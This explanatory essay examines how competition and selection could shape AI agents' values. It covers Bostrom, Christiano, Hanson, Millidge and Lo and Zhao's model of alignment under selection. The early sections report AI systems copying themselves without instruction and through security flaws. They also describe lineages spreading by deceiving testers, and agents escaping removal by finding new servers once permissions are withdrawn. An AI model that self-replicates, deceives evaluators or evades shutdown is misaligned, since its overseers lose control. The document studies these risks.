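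In July 2026 the journal *PNAS*, which had published the original paper, printed a short version of Boudry's criticism with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They wrote that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that some had made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They accepted that evolution hadn't produced these abilities, but said they make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also argued that governments shouldn't wait for certainty, because the collapse of society is one of the possible outcomes.

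In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that too much caution also does harm. By his account, opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, left tens of thousands of children blind or stunted. He allows that the worst and least reversible dangers may be an exception, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon such agents could become a threat.

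Boudry's deeper objection is that AI systems have nothing at stake. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the disguise works, whereas he says a language model gains nothing by fooling anyone. This is true of a single running copy, but selection acts on lineages. Developers release versions that pass their tests and discard those that fail, so a lineage can grow because its members deceive the testers, even if no copy cares about the outcome. Boudry's argument is stronger when he says that it takes a great many generations of blind selection to create a drive for self-preservation, which AI systems haven't had. But if developers created such a drive by accident or on purpose, selection would only have to spread it, which is much quicker.

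### Signs that control is passing to open competition

Rana and Singh suggest asking of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to check, each of which can show who is in control: how the system makes copies, what the copies inherit, how they come to differ, what makes some of them succeed, and what they can reach in the outside world.

| Property | Humans are in control if… | Open competition is taking over if… |
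| --- | --- | --- |
| Making copies | somebody approves and pays for them | agents obtain machines and start copies themselves |
| Inheritance | developers decide what the next version keeps | agents pass on memories, tools and code that nobody has reviewed |
| Variation | developers make or approve the changes | agents rewrite themselves or combine parts without approval |
| Success | systems spread because they serve the people who pay for them | systems spread because they are good at getting resources or avoiding removal |
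| Access | people can withdraw permissions | agents find other accounts or servers when people block the old ones |

The danger comes when one system combines all five properties, and a system can have some without the others. For example, a computer worm copies itself but may never change, and an assistant that rewrites its own notes can change a great deal without being able to copy itself. Inheritance and variation have moved furthest from human control, since some assistants already update their own instructions and tools. Copying has moved much less, because although AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, hardly any agents can pay for the computers they run on.

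The clearest sign that people no longer decide which agents multiply would be a lineage that kept growing after its owner stopped paying for it and tried to shut it down. An earlier sign might appear in the records of companies that rent out computers. As long as people are in control, the fastest-growing lineages should be those whose customers renew, and lineages should shrink when their customers leave. If growth increasingly depended on how quickly agents replaced deleted copies, selection would be favouring the ability to survive without people's consent, even if most agents still had owners and did useful work.

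## How competition selects against values that cost resources

Agents that spend time on music multiply more slowly than rivals that don't, whether or not people still own them. Bostrom feared that such competition could strip a society of everything people value even as it kept growing richer and more intelligent. He called agents eudaemonic if they stay conscious and do some things for their own sake, and he described two ways they could be outcompeted.

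### Nobody home, or nothing but work

In one scenario, emulations outsource more and more of their thinking to specialist firms that sell mental modules. They start with arithmetic, then hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to scan their goals and make their decisions. Modules that follow a shared standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Bostrom compares emulations that still do all this themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. These emulations may enjoy the work, but they get less done, and the outsourcers gradually replace them. The result could be a dense network of trading modules in which nothing is conscious.

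Such a network might be far more intelligent than any human. But Bostrom points out that companies and states are also highly complex, and most people value them only for what they do for human beings. A civilisation made up entirely of such things would be enormously wealthy but in a sense uninhabited, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, so long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

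The scenario fails if modules work best in roughly human-sized bundles. A mathematics module might need a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module. Similarly, firms often make their own parts because finding and supervising suppliers costs money. Bostrom accepts that minds might work this way but sees no reason to count on it, because human minds evolved when nothing could copy a module or send signals quickly between brains.

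The scenario also fails if consciousness comes automatically with intelligence. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it an open question whether every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. If so, competition that favors intelligence would preserve consciousness, though it might still remove joy.

In Bostrom's other scenario, everybody stays conscious, but agents compete best by doing "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Agents that make time for friendship, jokes, sport or philosophy multiply more slowly than others, and eventually hardly any of them are left.

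People danced and told jokes even in the Stone Age, when life was hard, so these habits can't have been entirely wasteful. One explanation is that they are signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, and perhaps only someone with a quick mind can be funny. Competition might preserve wit and music if digital agents also needed to advertise their qualities, but Bostrom doubts it. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which agents that copy themselves don't need. Lenders already judge borrowers by their bank statements rather than their watches, and an auditor who could inspect an agent's mind directly would have even less use for display. The displays that survived might also not be worth having, like the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth to gain prestige.

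### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted." In the first, fitter agents take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of its wealth keeps falling. He would call the second outcome a disaster too, because other agents would use up matter and energy that could have supported more meaningful lives.

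Eudaemonic agents can have more resources even as their share falls. If they go from owning everything to owning 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times as large, they have ten times as much as before. Bostrom acknowledges that unconscious robots that own property could be good for eudaemonic agents if they enlarged the total enough. He measures the loss against what eudaemonic agents could have had, so it can occur while they grow steadily richer.

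The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) popularized the extinction version in *Meditations on Moloch*. In his example, some rats land on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rats make art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander finds the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and parents' competition for houses near good schools. Whenever someone can gain an advantage by giving up something valuable, the others have to give it up too or lose. Once everyone has given it up, nobody has an advantage and all of them have lost something they valued.

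Carlsmith thinks the essay doesn't sufficiently separate two problems. In an arms race, both countries would rather have small armies, so both would gain from an agreement they could trust. Whether all the rats would gain from an agreement depends on what the winners want. If the sect that gave up art still misses it, every rat would be better off under a rule that set aside an hour a day for art. But the sect has no reason to agree if it never cared for art, since the rule would only leave it with less food. Better ways of making binding agreements could therefore end many arms races without saving the rats' art.

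### What one per cent costs

How quickly an agent loses ground depends on how much it spends. Call the money left after running costs its surplus, and suppose that a pure multiplier, which spends its whole surplus on more copies, grows at rate g. An agent that spends a fraction c of its surplus on other things grows at g(1 − c). If the two start out equally numerous, then after time t

spender's numbers / multiplier's numbers = e^(g(1 − c)t) / e^(gt) = e^(−cgt)

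This ratio halves every ln 2 / (cg) units of time, while the multiplier doubles every ln 2 / g. The ratio therefore halves once for every 1/c doublings of the multiplier, regardless of how long a doubling takes.

If an agent spends 1 per cent of its surplus on its values, its odds halve after 100 doublings, by which time the multiplier has grown about 10^30-fold. One kilogram of computers that doubled 100 times would weigh more than half as much as the Sun, and a million tonnes would reach that weight after only 70 doublings. After those 70 doublings, an agent that started with half of the population would have 38 per cent if it spent 1 per cent of its surplus throughout, almost 49 per cent if it spent 0.1 per cent, and 0.8 per cent if it spent 10 per cent. Growth inside one solar system therefore lasts long enough to nearly eliminate values that take 10 per cent of the surplus, but not those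 that take 1 per cent or less.

### When there is no surplus

The calculation assumes that spending shrinks along with the surplus. But the price of music doesn't fall just because an agent's pay does. Suppose that running an agent costs a dollar an hour and its music costs another cent.

| Hourly pay ($) | Surplus before music (cents) | Share of surplus spent on music | Rival's doublings until the music lover's odds halve |
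| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.00 | 400 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 1.10 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1.02 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | More than all of it | The rival has stopped growing, and the music lover is losing money |

In the last row, pay has fallen to running cost, as it does in a Malthusian equilibrium. The music lover loses a cent an hour. If it has saved ten dollars, it can run for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, before its machine goes to an agent that doesn't want music. A taste that would have been almost harmless during the boom now drives out every agent that has it, although it costs the same as before. Alexander's rats are in this position because the island is already full when they give up art.

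An agent can escape if it has property to live on, like an emulation that saved its early earnings. At a return of 5 per cent a year, about $1,750 pays for the music indefinitely, and rivals can't buy that property unless the agent sells. The kind of defeat eudaemonic agents suffer may therefore depend on how much they own when pay falls to running cost, and on whether anybody can take it from them.

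### Multiplying now and spending later

An agent that loves music doesn't have to listen to it straight away. Suppose that one music lover spends 10 per cent of its surplus on music through all 70 doublings, while another saves everything until the end. The saver finishes with 128 times as much as the spender. Even counting what the spender has already spent on music, the saver has about 115 times as much to devote to it. Until then, the saver behaves exactly like an agent that hates music, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

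Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, uses this reasoning against the idea that evolution must eventually remove altruism. He describes two ways the future might go well. In one, people pursue their own interests and bargain with each other, which produces a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. He argues that people who expect cut-throat competition tend to dismiss the altruists too quickly, because somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers as somebody who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

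He offers two explanations for why history hasn't worked this way. Animals don't reason back from a distant goal to what they should do today, so evolution had to give them a direct desire for food and mates. Parents also can't choose their children's values. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, because they grow by hiring from the same population as everyone else, and the new employees' ordinary values slowly displace the founder's. Agents that could plan far ahead and determine their successors' values would escape both limits.

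According to Christiano, selection then favours patience. The most influential people in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens in a thousand years, and wishes about one's own near future would die out. A music lover that wants to hear something this evening would therefore be selected against, as Bostrom feared, and only one that wants music to exist in the distant future could wait.

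Christiano is optimistic because he thinks most selfish wishes concern the near term, while people's wishes for the distant future more closely resemble their moral views. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's long-term wishes might be ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also suspects that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources, since few others would be trying to create happy lives. If so, a decline in altruists' share of resources would matter much less than extinction.

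Christiano later called the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith explains it with a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness and an AI system that wants to maximize paperclips. The utilitarian can copy everything the AI system does to gain resources, and the two need to differ only in what they finally build.

Carlsmith also separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values concern. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at guarding. An emulation could likewise hand all its work to unconscious modules and still have them support conscious beings. Those beings would use resources without producing any, but the emulation could wait to support them until competition has eased. Outsourcing all work removes consciousness only if whoever directs the work doesn't care about consciousness or never has the resources to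 support it.

Bostrom expected societies that foresaw defeat to cut back on enjoyable activities before any rival overran them, and he counted this as a loss. An observer could distinguish this from the patience Christiano describes only if the societies later resumed those activities.

### What has to hold while agents wait

Waiting works only if the agents still want the same thing at the end. Suppose a lineage is saving so that it can later devote resources to music, but at each doubling 1 per cent of its members stop caring about music. After 70 doublings, only about half would still care. If the lineage could prevent this by spending 1 per cent of its surplus on checks, it would finish with about 62 per cent as many agents as a lineage that put all its surplus into copying itself, and all of them would care about music. The checks would therefore leave more agents who care about music,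 but a rival that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip them and grow faster. Carlsmith worries about a more specific change, in which agents that gather resources for a purpose come to value the gathering itself and so have no reason to stop.

Patient agents also needn't have good aims. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replied to Christiano that religious and political fanatics care about the distant future too. The paper uses the replicator equation, in which a group's share grows when the group spreads faster than average:

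rate of change of a group's share = share × (group's rate of spread − average rate of spread)

In one example, people with values like Christiano's start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. Christiano's allies peak at about 20 per cent, when the fanatics are already half the population. The rates are invented, and Crawford considers it implausible that any fanatical group would spread faster forever, but it is no more plausible that Christiano's allies would always spread faster than every kind of fanatic.

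Caring about the future can also make an agent slow to take drastic, irreversible steps, because the agent knows a mistake might ruin millions of years or wants time to work out what is really valuable. Crawford points out that people with only short-term aims still take such steps, and that their decisions can unintentionally shape the distant future.

An agent can't postpone some values until after it has grown, because they concern how it behaves while growing. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a rival whose success depends on lying. If the fastest way to grow uses workers that suffer, an agent that objects to suffering has to grow more slowly or cause the harm it wants to prevent. Carlsmith adds that humans are fragile, so agents that want to protect them have a weakness their rivals lack. Bad values can also handicap an agent, but it would be surprising if no rival had any advantage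 over agents with good values.

The savings also have to be safe. Bostrom doubts that property rights would always hold if agents that care only about growth became very powerful. Those agents might seize eudaemonic agents' wealth in a coup or get governments to pass laws that gradually transfer it. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Waiting until the end reduces this difference, because a patient agent is as productive as its rivals while it waits.

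Even open war might not eliminate eudaemonic agents. Bostrom sees no reason why they should all fight on the same side against everyone else. If agents could prove their permanent loyalty, for example by letting allies scan their minds and control their motives, rival coalitions would compete for their support. Eudaemonic agents that joined the losing side might lose everything, but those that joined the winning side could secure lasting protection in return, since the winners couldn't break the agreement.

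Free riding could also make the plan fail. A million agents might all want happy beings to exist in the distant future but not care who creates them. Each sees that its own contribution would hardly affect whether such beings exist, so it spends its resources elsewhere, and nobody creates them. Bostrom expects markets to undersupply eudaemonic life for this reason. The problem is smaller for Christiano's altruists if they care how many happy lives there are, since each contribution then adds to that number regardless of what others contribute.

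Finally, saving resources to spend on one's values later works only if the competition ends. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson warns that people who are content to pursue their present values with the resources they have must accept that "tendencies like yours will become a declining fraction of future behavior". Agents avoid this decline while they save, but it begins when they start spending if their rivals are still expanding.

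### Hanson's race for the stars

Space is the hardest case for postponement because it is so large that the race could last a very long time. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who travel between stars in "seeds", vessels that land, grow into colonies and eventually launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unclaimed star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson also assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the process has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

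The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next stars is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has accumulated by launch, after paying for its launching equipment, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. A generation lasts as long as the colony grows, plus the flight and the time it takes to stop and settle. Frontier settlers choose the strategy that gives the greatest distance per generation divided by the length of a generation, subject to G being at least 1.

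Hanson shows that G, the average number of successors each colony leaves, must be exactly 1 at the frontier. If more than one seed per colony regularly survived and found a star, some descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead. They would then be the frontier, and the same argument would apply to them until each colony left one successor on average, as each agent does in a Malthusian equilibrium.

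Suppose a colony's resources double every year for 40 years and then stop growing, at which point it has enough for about a trillion seeds. Seeds fly at almost the speed of light, half of them are lost in every light year, and survivors need ten years to stop and settle. The fastest strategy is to grow for the full 40 years and then send every seed 40 light years, with one arriving on average. Each generation takes 90 years, so the frontier advances at about 44 per cent of the speed of light.

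Frontier settlers would devote vast resources to making their seeds tougher. Suppose a colony must send out a trillion seeds to get one through. If seeds were lost half as often per light year, a million would be enough, so the colony could spend up to a million times as many resources on each. If the loss rate halved again, a thousand would be enough. A colony with other goals would be tempted to divert some of these resources to them, but at the frontier all the resources go into seeds.

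If a colony in the example and its descendants each keep 1 per cent of their resources for music, an average of only 0.99 seeds per colony arrives. After 500 generations, the lineage's expected number of frontier colonies is less than 1 per cent of what it was at the start. The lineage can avoid this decline by aiming its seeds about 0.015 light years short of the usual 40. One seed per colony then still arrives on average, but the lineage advances 0.02 per cent more slowly. After the frontier has travelled 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy, the lineage is about 20 light years behind. It no longer holds the frontier, but whether it has lost much of the galaxy depends on how densely others have settled the stars just behind the frontier.

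Hanson expects settlers who fall behind to keep chasing the frontier if they inherited their ancestors' preferences. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, might not be worth the delay. He suggests that such a wave could already have passed our region, which would help explain why a survey of 230 nearby stars found none with even 1 per cent of its light blocked by large structures.

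Slower settlers with different preferences might use the resources that the first wave leaves behind. Hanson acknowledged that later waves could live on resources that grew too slowly to interest the first, and he called this perhaps the most serious omission from his model. He also left out property rights and cooperation among colonies behind the frontier. Hanson (2008) added the assumption that technology has reached its physical limits, and again described the edge of the settled region, not its centre.

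### Can settlers wait until the universe is full?

Shulman expected superorganisms to dominate an unregulated economy, but he thought that settlers who want to create rich and happy lives could do well in space. In 2012 he imagined a race between such settlers, called Eudaimonians, and Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand just as fast if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the last galaxies they can get to.

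To do this, their probes need a few extra instructions. A probe already carries an enormous amount of data on navigation and manufacturing, so Shulman estimated that the instructions might take up an extra billionth of its memory and slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. At nearly the speed of light, that is a delay of less than four days, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

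If space went on forever, even this tiny handicap would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take almost everything beyond them. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance, billions of light years away, are receding too fast for any probe to catch. The race therefore has an end, and as it approaches, burning another star system for a little more speed gains less and less. The Eudaimonians can stop burning them while there is still plenty left to use.

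Hanson agreed that this could work if patient settlers controlled a large part of the early frontier, competed as aggressively as everyone else, and began using their stars only once they were too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. His answer is convincing as long as the program stays intact over billions of years of travel, as machines build new machines at every stop.

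Postponement thus saves some of what Hanson's race would destroy, but the Eudaimonians also have to burn resources while the race lasts. If everybody in the race has some use for the stars, they would all gain by agreeing to go more slowly. Carlsmith worries about rivals that value consumption and expansion in themselves, which he also calls locusts. Such a rival might burn each galaxy it reaches to get to the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an AI system that wanted only paperclips would find this wasteful and might agree to stop, but a locust has no reason to agree.

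Carlsmith admits that he has picked the most awkward possible rival, and that real competition may never produce it. Nobody obviously benefits from building a locust. But rivals don't have to be pure locusts to be a problem. If agents that have come to enjoy expansion for its own sake grow slightly faster than agents that plan to stop, selection would favour that enjoyment at every stage.

It also matters whether settlers who stop can defend themselves. People often tell Carlsmith that defenders would have the advantage in a war between star systems, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on the published talk put the probability of this at about 80 per cent and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly a fifth of the future's expected value. If attackers have the advantage, competition would continue even after settlers reach the last galaxy. Settlers would have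 to keep turning their resources into weapons, and those who had waited billions of years to put their resources into happy lives would have to keep waiting.

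## When competition favours cooperation and help to humans

Christiano's patient altruists keep their values by acting like everybody else until the competition ends. But competition might also reward some of what people value while it is still going on, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. Humans evolved under Malthusian competition and still ended up with kindness, curiosity and a sense of fairness, so that competition can't always destroy them.

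### Why the sea is full of different plankton

Millidge answered Alexander's story of the rats that give up art with the example of plankton. Plankton are enormously varied, even though they drift in a fairly uniform ocean, live off the same sunlight and multiply until resources run short. If scarcity always favoured a single best type, he argued, one super-plankton should have replaced all the others.

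One reason he gives is that energy an organism spends on one ability isn't available for another, so no species can be best at everything. Another is that improving any one ability usually brings smaller and smaller gains. A third is that the presence of one species creates openings for others.

The main reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When a species becomes abundant, others gain more by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. This shrinks its advantage, and species with different strategies recover. Millidge compares this to people banding together against somebody who is about to take over.

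The same could happen to digital agents. Suppose fraudsters study a new trading agent's behaviour as it spreads. The more common it becomes, the more they take from it, until it no longer grows faster than its rivals. As in a crowded trade, several designs then remain in the market.

This explains variety, but not why any of the designs would love music. A music-loving agent might survive because few fraudsters have studied it. But the same agent without the taste for music would be just as unfamiliar to them and would use fewer resources, so it would replace the music lover. Frequency dependence protects a trait only if being rare makes the trait itself more useful. Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, so his argument depends on humans.

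### Where kindness might have come from

Alexander thought values could survive where there is slack, meaning that competition is too weak to penalize waste. Millidge disagrees, arguing that traits drift without competition and that most of the possible results are neither fit nor attractive to us.

Millidge thinks human values came from competition, because cooperating is a very good way to compete. A group that works together can easily defeat individuals fighting one another. Affection and friendship make people help those who will help them later. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore the rest. Play and curiosity lead them to learn things they otherwise never would. Pets and other animals show many of the same drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he suspects that AI societies might develop something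 similar.

Millidge describes ideas such as duty, charity and liberalism as methods that societies developed to keep large groups cooperating, and that each generation has to teach to the next. Language models learn these ideas from the same books as people do, so they don't have to evolve them from scratch.

One commenter on the talk replied that evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways. Another tool-using species might have had social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. If so, AI systems might be likely to cooperate, but their cooperation need not resemble human friendship.

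### What cooperation depends on

Suppose an honest deal earns two agents $3 each, while cheating earns the cheat $5 once and ends the relationship. If each deal has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, an honest agent can expect $30 in total, far more than it would get by cheating. If the chance is below 40 per cent, cheating pays better. A much stronger agent might take the $5 every time, because the weaker one couldn't stop it.

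Millidge lists the conditions under which he expects cooperation to produce human-like values, and ways in which AI agents might not meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What could go wrong with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One agent could become too strong for all the others |
| Gains from trade | Both sides lose if they stop dealing | Agents with a single obsessive goal have less to offer each other |
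| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future business | Probably little, since AI agents may live longer and remember more |
| Cheating is possible | Many values exist to prevent it | Agents that can read each other's minds may not need those values |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | Agents may be able to calculate exactly when stealing pays |
| Separate individuals | Agents have to bargain with each other | Agents could merge instead |

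On the first condition, he points out that an agent can be stronger than any other agent without being stronger than all of them together, in which case it still needs allies.

Millidge also thinks AI agents could cooperate much better than people do. They could share their internal states directly instead of using words, and check each other's code for dishonest plans. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because rulers couldn't trust their generals or tax collectors, but an AI system could send copies of itself to do these jobs. He imagines such copies and their allies combining into minds far larger than any today, with the constant risk that some part starts reproducing for its own benefit, like a cancer.

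Better memory helps cooperation only if everyone can tell who they are dealing with. A cheat can escape its bad reputation by switching to a new account, which is easier for software than for a person.

Millidge hopes that a merged mind would have broadly appealing values, since nobody who dislikes paperclips would join a mind that cares only about them. A commenter replied that the paperclip mind could offer a compromise. If an agent that wants staples has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the two could merge into a mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both might gain. By that logic, people would have influence in proportion to what they could contribute or threaten, which might be very little.

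### Cooperation without friendship

Commenting on *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, published on the internet forum LessWrong, one reader argued that capable agents could cooperate without valuing cooperation. Evolution made people care about their friends for their own sake. An AI system might instead help others because it has worked out that helping serves some other goal. It could then turn that conclusion into a habit rather than repeat the calculation every time.

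The commenter doubts that such a habit would last, because even people who aren't good at strategy drop habits that stop being useful. A child who always asks her parents for a lift stops asking once she can drive. An agent that helps its allies out of habit would betray them soon after betrayal became profitable, only a little later than an agent that recalculates every time. The same agent also wouldn't need to enjoy play or feel curious, because it could work out when exploring was worthwhile.

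This objection fits Christiano's point that evolution had to give animals direct desires because they can't plan towards a distant goal. Human friendship is good evidence of what competition produces among creatures with that limitation. It is much weaker evidence about agents that can plan, and Millidge's own conditions include limited computation.

Agents that can plan might still do better by really caring about others if their minds can be inspected. Others may refuse to deal with an agent if they can see that it would betray them for a large enough gain. Lo and Zhao cite earlier models in which concern for others survives competition because others can observe and reward it. So the ability to inspect minds, which Millidge thinks might make some human values unnecessary, could also protect agents whose goodwill is genuine. However, an agent without any affection for others might earn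 the same trust through a promise built into its code that it can't break.

Other commenters pointed out that cooperation among AI systems might exclude humans. Humans have mostly been good to others of similar power, and their treatment of other species is a discouraging precedent. Some people cooperate even when it is against their own interests, which worked well while everyone else was human but could make them easy for AI systems to exploit. An agent that acquires more chips can fill them with copies of itself, so it may not need to cooperate with others to grow.

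One commenter concluded that no natural force, including competition and slack, systematically produces goodness. A defender of the talk largely agreed, but replied that competition *can* produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and that cooperation may be a common outcome even if it leaves humans out. This claim is weaker than the one the talk seemed to make, but it still counts against Alexander's view that competition eventually destroys everything of value.

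### Wit and music as advertisements

Play and art could survive as signals of ability in some markets, though Bostrom doubted that they would. Suppose a capable agent needs one hour to write a witty poem, an incapable agent needs twenty, and a customer offers a contract worth ten hours of an agent's time. Only capable agents will bother to write a poem, so the customer can hire the poets without testing them. An agent that gave up poetry to save time would then lose work.

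The market changes if customers can inspect agents directly, as Bostrom expects. A signal has to be hard to fake, but it can be easy to send if it is true. If an auditor can confirm in a minute that an agent is capable, the agent has no reason to spend an hour writing a poem to prove it.

In his comparison, any displays that survive could resemble the song of a nightingale or the croak of a toad. Whatever gives the best information for the fewest resources will win, and nothing ensures that it will be beautiful or fun.

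Display might last longest where agents can't inspect each other, for instance between rivals that keep their code secret. But an agent that wants to prove it can do accounts would probably do some accounts rather than make art, so art is unlikely to survive even there.

### Butler's argument turned into a model

None of these arguments gives AI systems a particular reason to help humans. Samuel Butler thought machines would have one because they depend on people, both to reproduce and, as he wrote in *The Press*, for "setting them right when they are sick".

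Lo and Zhao test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, dated November 2026. Their unit is an AI instance, defined as enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. A lineage passes on a fixed probability of being aligned, so a certain share of its instances is aligned in every generation.

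Most generations are normal, but with probability *p*, something damages the weights or equipment that a lineage's instances share, and all of them fail at once. Humans then restore some of them. An aligned instance gets help with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people direct their help. An instance that gets help leaves *h* extra successors. Every instance can also leave *a* successors through the lineage's own ability to restore itself. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors.

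| Average number of successors | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned instance | s × h + a | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h + a | m |

If people help at random, s is one half and both kinds do equally well after a failure. The aligned kind does worse the rest of the time, so selection favours no alignment at all.

This remains true even if all AI systems depend on people, as Butler's machines do. Suppose one lineage improves public health, and healthier people can then repair more machines. Competing lineages benefit from those repairs too, without contributing to the health work, so the helper gains no advantage over them. If the service uses 10 per cent of the helper's resources, a fully aligned lineage will halve in size relative to a self-directed one about every seven generations.

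### Help as insurance

Suppose that people help only aligned instances and that AI systems can't restore themselves. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shared failure, which wipes it out, while a fully aligned lineage survives but grows slowly. A mixed lineage does best, because its self-directed instances multiply quickly and people restore its aligned instances after a failure.

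If the aligned share is f, the lineage's average growth rate per generation is

p × ln(f × h) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − c × f))

Raising f increases the first term at the rate p/f and decreases the second at the rate (1 − p) × c / (1 − c × f). These rates are equal when f = p/c. If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, the best share is 20 per cent. The lineage then gives up 2 per cent of its growth in a normal generation so that a fifth of its instances qualify for help after a failure.

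The general formula is

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k) / (2s − 1)

where k = a/h, the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of what humans can do for it. If the result is negative the share is zero, and if it is above one the share is one. Applied to the same example, it gives these shares:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human help | Self-restoration at 20% of human help |
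| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the share to zero gives the two thresholds. Selection favours some alignment only if people direct their help more accurately than

s_min = ((1 − p) × c × (1 + k) + p) / ((1 − p) × c + 2p)

or, for a given accuracy, only if self-restoration stays below

k_max = (2s − 1) × p / ((1 − p) × c) − (1 − s)

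With p at 0.02, c at 0.10 and no self-restoration, s_min is about 86 per cent. With perfect accuracy, k_max is about 0.20. Lo and Zhao work through this second case themselves. In it, alignment disappears once AI systems can do for themselves about a fifth of what humans can do for them. The systems would still depend mostly on people at that point, so partial dependence is not enough to keep them aligned.

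People can also reward aligned systems when nothing has gone wrong, for example with money, data or chips. If the reward is a fraction B of normal output and people direct it with the same accuracy s, selection favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1) × B ≥ c. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule for help among relatives, with accurate targeting taking the place of relatedness. If helping takes 10 per cent of normal output and people are 90 per cent accurate, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. Routine rewards work better than rewards given after a disaster because they don't depend on how often disasters happen.

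### How the advantage disappears

Aligned behaviour earns its reward only while AI systems need human help and people direct it well. Selection can undermine both conditions.

A lineage can spend resources on restoring itself instead of helping people. Suppose that each unit spent on aligned behaviour brings the lineage nine units of help after a failure. The best lineages don't invest in self-restoration until it brings more than nine units per unit spent, and then they stop helping people altogether. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, where failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, the share of aligned instances drops at that point from about 45 per cent to zero. The lineage still spends about 4.5 per cent of its output on protection, but people no longer benefit from that spending.

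Growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each one's chance of getting help falls as the population grows. Suppose self-restoration starts at 5 per cent of human help. With perfect accuracy and the earlier values, about 15 per cent of instances are aligned. Once the population has doubled twice, human help per instance is a quarter of its initial level and the aligned share is below half a per cent. After a third doubling, no instances are aligned. The loss is permanent if the population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures repeatedly shrink the population and alignment can return. Growth also matters less if one repair, such as a software patch, fixes every instance at once.

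The people who direct the help may also stop checking how AI systems have behaved. Checking takes effort, while the benefits of good behaviour may reach everyone. In the model, people inherit the habit of either checking carefully or helping at random. If everyone shares the benefits equally, those who check always have fewer children than those who don't, so the habit of checking disappears.

If careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many people are careful at the start. Suppose careful people are perfectly accurate and the rest help at random. With p at 0.02, c at 0.10 and no self-restoration, more than 71 per cent of people have to be careful before selection favours any alignment. Checking brings careful people no benefit until that level is passed, after which more careful people mean more aligned AI, which makes care more rewarding. Selection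 is frequency-dependent, as it is for the plankton, but here being rare is a disadvantage.

A real society could use taxes to pay an agency to check carefully, instead of waiting for a gene for careful checking to evolve. This would spread the cost as widely as the benefit. The model leaves out such institutions, so its result on free riding applies mainly where nobody can organise one.

### When some help is too little

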